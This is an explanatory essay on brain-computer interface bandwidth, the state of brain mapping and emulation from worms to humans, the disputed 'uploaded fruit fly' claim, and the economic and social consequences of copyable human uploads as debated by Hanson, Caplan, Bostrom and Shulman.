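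Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, has a commercial reason to reject the limit, but he largely accepts it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he grants that it undermines stories in which people transcend their bodies by getting a faster connection. He also says that implants in the cortex already carry enough data for tasks alone. He defends faster devices for the experience they could give users. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could make the same decision by saying "left" to a robot, but would miss nearly everything that made the game fun.

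Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could direct a robot with a few spoken words, such as a request for a sip of beer. Angle replies that not everyone wants a beer poured into their mouth. He is right that control over one's own body is worth having for its own sake, and this is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost it. But a healthy person already has that control, so his argument doesn't give her a reason to get an implant.

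Angle also explains why an implant may need to record a slow mind in detail. A speed camera must take a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate, and an implant may likewise have to record a great deal of neural activity to find the few bits that make up a decision. More electrodes can therefore make a decoder more accurate, or help it work for more patients, without making anyone think faster.

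*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) raises a less settled objection. The existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body and a fixed interface, and somebody who grew up with a new kind of output might learn to use it in ways that no typist or speedcuber can. The most valuable change would be the ability to think several things at once. Meister told *Scientific American* that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would remove much of the puzzle, and that it is "a deep mystery" why people cannot do this. Nobody has proposed a way for an implant to make it possible. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suspects that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

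### What a healthy person would gain today

Suppose again that a lawyer's AI does the research and drafting while she spends an hour on decisions, and that she gives it 300 words of instructions in that hour. Typing them at an average speed takes her about six minutes, and dictating them takes about two. An interface that sent her instructions instantly would save two minutes compared with dictation, or roughly 3% of the hour. She would still spend the rest of the hour reading and deciding. An interface could halve her hour only if it also sped up her thinking, and no current device does that.

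She would also be using the same AI as a colleague with a laptop. If the AI became ten times more capable, both would benefit. Any difference between them would come from how the AI and the person exchange information, and the colleague's screen already delivers text as fast as he can read it.

The figures in the table leave some room for improvement. Average typing is about a third as fast as conversation, so people who mostly type could gain a good deal from something faster, but a microphone would give them most of that for almost nothing. An implant that decoded inner speech would add privacy, which is useful in an open-plan office. A better argument for an interface is that it might detect things its user would never bother to say. Naomi Bashkansky imagines a headband that detects when its wearer is confused by a graph. It would convey only a bit or two of information, but it would do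 so without interrupting the wearer. The value of this is hard to guess, because a camera pointed at the wearer's face might detect the same confusion from a frown.

These gains are small compared with the risks of brain surgery. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that Neuralink hoped to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, while current trials take only people whose conditions are severe enough to justify the risk. For now, an implant brings a paralysed person closer to what others can do by hand or by voice, but it does not yet put anyone ahead of people without one.

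### Writing into the brain

An implant that could write in memories or skills would not be subject to the limit of 10 bits per second. That limit describes what people can take in by paying attention, and a device that directly altered the connections between neurons could bypass attention.

By a rough calculation, 1,000 hours of practice at 10 bits per second, about half a year of full-time study, can put at most 36 million bits into a person's brain. That is about as much data as a single song. With a link running at 100,000 bits per second, she could learn as much in six minutes, though she would still make decisions at the old pace.

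Zheng and Meister consider whether the senses already teach the brain in some way that bypasses attention, and find no convincing proposal for how they would. They discuss kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems rewired, but only to reflect a narrower range of angles, which amounts to about two bits of learning. This is good evidence that natural experience offers no fast route into the brain, but it does not rule out an artificial one.

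Writing to the brain is much harder than reading from it, however. A decoder can work from a small sample of neurons, because the rest of the brain keeps working whether or not it is recorded. If the decoder misreads a few spikes, a language model can often repair the word. A device that writes has to make particular neurons fire at particular moments without activating their neighbours, but current from an electrode spreads and tends to excite nearby neurons too. The retina alone has about 100 types of neuron packed together, with different functions.

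Learning what to write into a brain is also harder than learning to read from it. Researchers could train Harrell's decoder by asking him to try to say a sentence they already knew and comparing it with his brain activity. To train a device that writes, they have to stimulate the brain, ask the person what she noticed and try again. That can work for a flash of light, but nobody knows what pattern of stimulation would produce a memory of Paris or the ability to read Arabic, and it probably differs between people.

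Attempts to restore sight show the difficulty. For decades, companies put electrodes in the eyes of blind people to stimulate the cells that feed the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister report that all of these patients remained legally blind, and that the main companies went out of business and left their hardware in people's eyes. A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, has since let some people who had lost their central vision read letters again. Neuralink wants to skip the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists its two trials of reading from the brain as active and its vision trial as upcoming, after a first implant in a blind cat. Musk has said he expects the picture to look like early Atari graphics at first.

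The cochlear implant is the great success in sending information into the nervous system. It has given hearing to more than a million people by stimulating the nerve of the inner ear. The signal is crude, but the user's brain learns to interpret it. The implant works partly because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, so engineers know which electrode should carry which sound, whereas memories have no such convenient layout.

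There is some evidence that brain stimulation can improve human memory. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They modelled how each patient's neurons fired when the patient remembered a picture, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns while the patient looked at new ones. Later recall improved by a little over a third on average. The stimulation helped patients remember pictures they had seen with their own eyes, but it did not give them any new information.

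A device that wrote skills into the brain would presumably have to reach much more of it than any electrodes do now. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, a company developing its own brain scanner, estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Ultrasound can cover far more. When neurons fire, more blood flows to them, and sound waves that bounce off the blood cells can reveal where. But blood flow responds slowly, over a second or more, and shows only indirectly what the neurons are doing.

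Merge Labs, a laboratory that Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to get round this by changing the neurons. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the lab has raised $252 million to combine ultrasound with engineered proteins. The proteins would change how neurons respond to sound waves, so that a device could detect the neurons' activity more directly. Sumner Norman, another co-founder, says that ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for current electrodes, and still resolve details a tenth of a millimetre across. That is sharp for a scanner, but a cube of brain that size holds dozens of neurons. Ultrasound can also influence what neurons do, so in principle it could write to the brain as well as read from it.

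Most of this technology does not exist in usable form. Gene therapy would probably have to deliver the proteins, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first version might sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain, so it would still need surgery. The founders want to build something safe enough to use themselves, and one of them, Alex Blania, thinks this will probably take many years.

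## How close is anyone to uploading a human mind?

Nobody is close to uploading a human mind. By late 2026 scientists had mapped the whole nervous systems of a tiny worm and a fruit fly, but nobody had turned either map into a faithful emulation of the animal. The largest piece of human brain imaged in the same detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain.

### Recording, mapping and running a brain

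Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity while the animal is alive, mapping the brain's structure after death, and running a model built from both.

Researchers usually record animals' brain activity with calcium imaging. They alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire, and then film the glow through a microscope. This lets them follow many neurons at once, but the glow changes too slowly to reveal every spike. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time. Mice are harder to image than small fish because their brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, surgeons have to use electrodes, and one of the best probes recorded about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.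 Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record a whole human brain neuron by neuron.

Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians have to slice it to image it under a microscope. The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, so people look for these errors and correct them, which is called proofreading. The finished map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Mapping has no physical limit as strict as the one on recording, since technicians can spend years imaging dead tissue. But images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

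To run the model, programmers give every neuron a rule for when to fire. One common rule treats the neuron as a leaky bucket. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the level in the bucket, which also drains over time, and the neuron fires when the level reaches a threshold. A quick burst of signals can therefore trigger a neuron that would not fire if the same signals arrived slowly. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let electric charge in and out.

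Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would fit on roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips the researchers use for comparison. The largest AI data centres have many more, but passing signals between the chips fast enough would be hard.

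A model that only matches a brain's outputs, like a language model trained on a diary, is called a simulation rather than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten properties, and no model of any animal scored highly on all of them.

### From a worm to a human

The table shows how far researchers had got with each animal, mostly according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
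|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, once a second | Holding position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but not as separate neurons | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
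| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly proofread | About 1 million | Responses of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, almost none proofread | About 100 per probe | Coarse patterns of activity in brain scans |

Attempts to simulate the worm C. elegans have had discouraging results. Its first connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, was published in 1986 after 15 years of work and combined slices from several worms. Almost four decades later, one of the most advanced models simulated 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduced a single kind of movement.

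Models of the human brain are much bigger but cruder. One team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion connections. The simulation used a cluster of about 14,000 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. No wiring map was available, so the team estimated the connections from medical scans that cannot resolve single neurons, and the model is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

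The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and that the twin's usefulness and feasibility are in doubt. Even a twin that predicted brain activity very well could be only a simulation, since a model can learn to predict activity without reproducing what causes it.

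Researchers are trying to map larger samples of mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme to develop the tools for mapping whole brains. Two of its projects set out to map up to 10 cubic millimetres each, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. One of them, led by Harvard, seems to have lost its federal funding in 2025 and continued without it.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

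Most of the news in 2026 concerned the fruit fly. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reported 166,691 neurons.

Six months earlier, Michael Andregg had made a much bolder claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Andregg runs Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to upload people so they can run faster than real time and keep up with AI. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it had 91% behavioural accuracy.

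Eon began with a model that Philip Shiu, now its head of engineering, had published with colleagues in 2024. (Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors.) Shiu's team took an earlier map of a female fly's brain, modeled every neuron as a leaky bucket, and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, the contact points between neurons. They could adjust only one other number, which set how strongly every synapse acted. They then checked the model against 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming, and it matched 91% of them. For instance, it could predict which neurons would become active when a fly tasted sugar. This is impressive for such a simple model, and good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information. Andregg's 91% appears to be the same figure. If so, it measures the accuracy of a brain model without a body, not how closely the fly in the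 video behaves like a real one.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company added the body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. If the neurons for steering are active, the fly turns. Software separate from the brain model, already trained to walk like a fly, moves the legs. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. Activity in the visual system has little effect on what the fly does, and the model cannot learn or form long-term memories.

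Because the body could already walk, the video reveals very little about the brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules would have looked much the same: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The fly still walked, so realistic walking is no evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain.

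Shiu largely agreed that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg argued that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replied that, on this view, any model that uses real wiring data is a partial upload, and Shiu's model already was one in 2024. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed-upon tests of success.

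The missing nerve cord also matters. *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) reports that, according to another new map, local circuits in the relevant body parts control many fly behaviours without a central hub in the brain. A person also depends on signals from the spinal cord, hormones and gut, so an uploaded brain would need a body or a good imitation of one.

### What a map would cost

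Mapping brains has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

Those figures are probably too low, because mammals' neurons are bigger and have more complicated shapes. A larval zebrafish brain has 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres. A mouse brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron, and a human brain about 17 times as much. Technicians have to slice and photograph all of that tissue, so the totals would be much higher if the cost rose in proportion to its volume.

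| Brain | At $100 per neuron | If cost follows volume |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | $10 million | $10 million |
| Mouse | $7 billion | $56 billion |
| Human | $8.6 trillion | $150 trillion |

The last figure is more than the world economy produces in a year. Nobody would pay that, so a human map depends on how fast the price falls. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to drop from $100 to about one cent, or 8,600-fold. For it to cost $1 million, which many rich people could afford, the price would have to fall 8.6 million-fold.

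The price fell 165-fold in the roughly 40 years between the worm and the zebrafish. At that rate, an 8,600-fold drop would take another 70 years, but it could happen much faster. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell more than 100,000-fold in the two decades after 2001, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

AI can help most with proofreading. Even with AI, the map of the male fly took 44 person-years of labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million person-years. Human neurons also take longer to check. Experts spent more than three and a half hours on each of the few cells they proofread in the cubic millimetre of human cortex.

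Proofreading has made up more than 95% of the cost of mapping mammalian tissue with electron microscopes. Newer software makes about a tenth as many important errors, which could bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. But even if proofreading became free, a project that had spent 95% of its money on it would still cost a twentieth as much. The rest of the 8,600-fold drop would have to come from cheaper slicing and imaging. At current speeds, imaging one human brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes a decade.

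Expansion microscopy might help. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells until a light microscope can resolve details that were too small before. One team imaged a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years to image a whole mouse brain, and a hundred would need between three and four years. Other researchers want more laboratories to have the existing technology. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes such a plan by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome.

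### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect and affordable map might not be enough, because nobody knows which details of a brain an emulation has to include. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but few of the molecules that determine how they respond. A brain also contains supporting cells called glia, direct electrical links between neurons, and neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons that do not touch. Mapping will be far harder if an emulation needs all of these, but if it can leave most of them out, simple models that treat neurons as leaky buckets might be nearly good enough.

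An experiment on worms suggests that a wiring map leaves out at least some details that matter. Researchers used light to activate single neurons in worms' heads and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, because some of them had travelled outside the synapses. A wiring map can be misleading even for an animal with 300 neurons, so it would be rash to rely on one alone for a human.

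Scientists would normally fill such gaps by recording the living brain, but they cannot record all of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to mammals. One group filmed more than 70,000 neurons of a single zebrafish for two hours and then set out to map the same fish's brain. This seems the most sensible plan available, but it could fail in at least two ways. Different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so a good match does not prove that the settings are right. The rules that work for fish also may not work for people.

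It is also unclear how anyone would know that a human upload had worked. Researchers can test a model of a fish's brain by checking whether it predicts activity that its makers never saw, and whether it reacts as the real fish does when they silence a group of neurons. If a person had died, there would be little to compare her upload with. Talking to the upload might convince her friends, but so might talking to a language model trained on her diary and messages. A better test would be to ask the upload about events that her friends remember but nobody wrote down. Correct answers would be strong evidence that the upload had captured her memories, although they would not settle whether it was the same person.

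### Waiting for the technology

People who expect to die before uploading is possible could have their brains preserved in the hope that someone will scan them later. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity, awarded a prize to a team that had preserved a pig's brain with chemicals and deep cold. Electron microscopes showed that its synapses had survived. But the neurons in a preserved brain no longer fire, so anyone emulating it would have to infer all of its activity from its structure.

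Neuroscientists are divided on whether a mind could be uploaded from a preserved brain. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough, in theory, for a successful emulation.

Forecasts of when it might happen vary widely. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading people. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, published a Monte Carlo model. It repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as how much computing an emulation needs and when scanning will be ready, and calculates a date from each set. If human emulation happens at all, the model's median date for it is 2059, with a 50% chance that it comes between 2047 and 2074. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected an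 emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. By contrast, techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

Eon's target looks out of reach, since nobody has mapped even a thirtieth of a mouse brain. The long forecasts are harder to judge because most are based on how fast people have worked in the past. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) says detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever come, but that AI could speed up the research. Extra help could matter a great deal because the field is so small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

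AI is speeding up the programming first. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that Google took ten years to map the fly brain, and a master's student with GPT-6 then took two days to get it flying in the video game Minecraft. Software that once needed a team now takes days, but the speed of slicing tissue, running microscopes and measuring living neurons still depends on the equipment and the animals. According to Preserving Hope, even a true fly upload will probably need years of experiments in which someone guides a glass electrode to one neuron at a time.

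Very capable AI might shorten that work too, by designing better microscopes, running robotic laboratories or finding that most of the measurements are unnecessary. Human uploads could then come decades earlier than the neuroscientists in the survey expected. But an AI that could do all this would probably already be better than people at most research, so uploads would arrive after the superhuman AI that Andregg wants them to keep up with.

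## What would happen once minds could be copied and run faster?

If people could copy minds and run them faster, copies of a few people might do most of the world's work within years, and everyone else would have to live on what they owned or were given. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out this scenario in more detail than anyone. It depends on uploads arriving before AI that can do the same work, which now looks unlikely.

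### What genes cannot do

A copy of an uploaded surgeon would have the surgeon's skills and could start work at once, whereas a surgeon's identical twin would still have to go through medical school. The copy and the original would then slowly become different people as they had different experiences. If an upload and all her copies each made one copy a day, there would be about 134 million of them after 27 days, provided someone paid for enough computers to run them.

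An upload could also run faster on more hardware:

subjective time = speed ratio × calendar time

An upload's speed ratio is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain, and its subjective time is how much time passes for it. At a ratio of 1,000, 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, pass in one calendar day.

| Speed ratio | Subjective time in one calendar day | Subjective time in 25 calendar years |
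|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 minutes | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 day | 25 years |
| 10 | 10 days | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 25,000 years |

The largest brain simulation so far ran at about a hundredth of real-time speed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer chips already have clock speeds millions of times faster than neurons fire. They think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware.

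Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that the cost of running an upload rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Running one uploaded surgeon at 1,000 times ordinary speed would therefore cost about as much as running a thousand copies of her at ordinary speed, and either would provide a thousand years of work per calendar year. Speed helps most with tasks that one mind has to do in sequence. A fast upload could get through six years of textbooks in just over two days, while a thousand copies reading at ordinary speed would still need six years. An employer could also train one upload quickly and then copy her a million times. But surgeons also learn by watching patients recover, which would take as long as before.

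### Why wages would fall

Hanson first set out his argument in 1994, in *If Uploads Come First*. He assumed that AI would prove extremely hard to build. A programmer who knows the language a piece of software is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how the software works. Similarly, scientists might learn to model small parts of the brain, and so emulate a whole one, long before they could write an intelligent program from scratch. Human labour would still be valuable, so investors would pay to create uploads who could do it.

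Suppose an investor offers to lend an uploaded contract lawyer the money for a copy of herself. The copy would begin with no house, no spouse and a large debt. The lawyer might still agree if she expected the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and have a life worth living. Most uploads might refuse, but a few who accepted would be enough for Hanson's argument, because they could keep making copies for as long as the work paid enough. Wages for contract lawyers would then fall to nearly the lowest that any capable upload would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers would be copies of that upload.

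The same could happen in professions where no upload had any training. A copy could borrow money to learn the job, and later copies would share the cost, much as a software company spreads the cost of writing a program over all its customers. But Hanson thought a profession full of copies might be short of new ideas. He also expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would have no ordinary bodies.

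Copying also means that employers would need very few different people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Google now has to find a thousand people to fill a thousand programming jobs, but with uploads it could copy one brilliant, hard-working programmer a thousand times. The second-best programmer might never get a job, even if she were almost as good.

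In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls uploads "ems" and all the copies of one person a "clan". He estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be no more than about four times the cost of running an upload. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. That is many more originals than the "first few dozen" he mentioned in 1994, but only about one living person in eight million. A typical upload would run at about 1,000 times human speed and might work 12 subjective hours a day. Most would be temporary copies that did one short task and then ended.

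An unmodified lawyer could not save her job by accepting lower pay. As Shulman and Bostrom note, wages that cover a digital mind's running costs may be too low to keep a human alive.

### Living on investments

Hanson expects unmodified humans to become something like retirees. They would own all the land, shares and patents at the start, and these would become far more valuable in an economy full of cheap, skilled workers. He assumes this economy would double every month. An investment of $10,000 that kept pace would grow to about $41 million in a year. People who had lived on wages and saved nothing would still have nothing, so the arrival of uploads would also divide unmodified humans from one another.

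Hanson knew this and advised readers to own a variety of assets and rely less on wages. He thought governments under pressure to act should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban copying, but he admitted that political systems have often failed to reach such bargains.

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked the scenario in a post for Econlib (2016). One of his complaints was that Hanson called humans marginal when they would be fabulously rich and "ultimately in charge", like the shareholders of a company. A more serious one was that they might not stay rich for long. Uploads would live through millennia in each calendar year. If each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, Caplan calculated, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. That figure corresponds to about 100 generations:

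1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At Hanson's typical speed, a calendar year would contain only 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk for that year would be 18%. Over five years, it would still reach 63%.

In an exchange that Caplan quotes in a second Econlib post (2016), Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. His hope rests on the fact that hardly anyone robs retirees today, partly because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everyone's property. Uploads would have a further reason to respect those laws, because they would want to retire safely themselves once their minds became too inflexible to compete, which Hanson expects to happen after a few subjective centuries. An upload running 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would finish a 200-year career in about ten weeks.

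Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation is equally likely to take the property, which is doubtful. Laws that had lasted a thousand years might be very secure, or uploads who no longer remembered human life might care less about them. But he is right that in each calendar year, property rights would have to survive roughly as much history as has passed since the Norman Conquest.

The two economists also disagree about growth. Hanson bases his estimate partly on how long factories take to produce machines worth as much as their own, which he puts at one to three months, and partly on how sharply growth accelerated when farming and then industry began. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce raw materials, would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replies that people have overcome similar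 obstacles before, but Caplan responds that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome them faster and faster.

Caplan's argument is more convincing, since two earlier accelerations are very little evidence to extrapolate from. But slow growth would undermine the comforting part of Hanson's scenario, in which investments replace lost wages, more than the alarming part, in which wages fall. Copying could push down wages even if the economy didn't double every month, although a shortage of computers would slow the process. At a return of 6% a year, however, savings take about 12 years to double, so many people would lose their wages long before their investments could replace them.

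### Would AI take the work first?

Alexander thought AI built from scratch would probably come before uploads. Hanson had concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away, because AI experts he asked informally said their fields had come about 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave much shorter estimates, and that Hanson had not applied the same scrutiny to his own guess that uploads would take about a century. He added that engineers usually build a machine before they understand its biological counterpart, as they did when they developed combustion engines for cars without first copying muscles.

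Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that his expertise was in what would happen if cheap uploads came next, and that he claimed less about how likely this was. He was still presenting the scenario in a recorded 2026 talk, *The Age of EM*.

Alexander's view has held up better so far. Hanson's book assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive, but AI has since advanced very quickly, while nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computers capable of subjective experience. The experts thought that brain simulations were the most likely kind to have such experience in principle, but that AI based on machine learning would probably have it first. Of those surveyed, 89% thought it unlikely that any digital mind would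 arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

If human-level AI arrives before uploading, the economic pressure in Hanson's scenario mostly disappears. Nobody would lend a lawyer the money to copy herself if an AI could draft the same contracts for less. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became cheap enough to compete, so if AI comes first, that era may never begin.

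So far AI has changed jobs more clearly than it has removed them. Humlum and Vestergaard, quoted in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT launched. But AI has become far more capable since those two years ended in late 2024. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), thinks AGI could make labour "optional for the economy".

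Companies can copy AI and run it faster too, so human wages might still fall much as Hanson described. Uploads would then live on savings or public support, as unmodified humans would, although they might need less money. The main exception would be work that customers or the law reserve for humans. If courts accepted uploads as human, copies of one outstanding judge could sit in every courtroom in the country. That would bring back the pressure to copy people in jobs closed to AI.

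### What competition might remove

People might also copy themselves for company, influence or safety. If copying were unrestricted, the people who wanted the most copies and could pay for them would make up a growing share of the population. Hanson thought that the people who spread fastest would be capable, willing to work for very little, and untroubled by the end of a copy, which they might regard as no worse than forgetting a party. The values of uploads as a group could therefore drift far from those of most humans, even if no individual upload's values changed.

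Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Human populations grow slowly, since children take years to mature and many couples want only a few. An upload population could double in days or less, and its average income would soon fall close to subsistence. Even a small advantage in productivity could then determine who survived. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, feared that this kind of selection could remove most of what makes life worth living.

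In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads rent specialised mental modules, first to do their accounts, then to put their thoughts into language, and finally to make their personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there might be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy it. In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but they do repetitive work without pause and have no time for humour, music or friendship.

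Bostrom considers the hope that play would survive as a way of showing off, since people who dance well or tell good jokes reveal something about their health and intelligence. He doubts it would, because much of this display exists to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. An upload could also prove her abilities by letting an auditor inspect her mind.

He was arguing only against confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, and did not predict either outcome. Alexander was gloomier about Hanson's uploads. He expected employers to give them the equivalent of precisely targeted stimulants, and perhaps to control the reward centres of their brains, until they could think about nothing but work. Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems,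 and that workers who only do their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

This reply is good for the early years, when engineers could make only small changes to a mind they barely understood. It is much weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which uploads could eventually take minds apart and recombine them. Hanson said he offered no long-term assurances.

### Copies that act as one body

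Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that the uploads most successful in competition would be groups of copies willing to die for their group's shared aims. He compared these groups to colonies of social insects.

Uploads willing to be deleted would be extremely useful to employers. A company could save an upload's state when she was rested and alert, then start a new copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. No copy would ever be tired or bored, and Shulman thought this might make uploads several times more productive at short tasks. The company could also try out thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best-trained copy as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. Uploads who wanted to go on living would resist this, so they would cost more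 to employ.

Saved states would also make loyalty more reliable. People's values change with experience, but a group could replace each copy with a fresh one before its values drifted. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard it as routine deletion and make new copies on the hardware it captured.

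In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that organisms and organisations share values fairly well on a small scale but much less well on a large one. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that keeps restarting from a single saved state would therefore adapt and invent less. Hanson also thought that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an upload could agree before copying herself that each copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

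Hanson's reply is convincing for an economy, where a group that stopped learning would fall behind. But in an army or a police force, obedience may matter more than invention, and a million copies of one trusted officer would be useful to a government even if they never had a new idea.

### Votes and claims on resources

Copies could gain power without violence if they were allowed to vote. In a country with 100 million voters, an upload whose copies doubled in number every day would have a majority in under four weeks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to control taxes, benefits and the system of property rights.

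Welfare payments would have the same problem. If a government paid 100 million people $1,000 a month and 900 million uploads then qualified, the same budget would provide only $100 each. That might pay for an upload's hardware but would not feed a human. Dividing the money by need would not help humans either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If everyone's life counts equally, there is a strong argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

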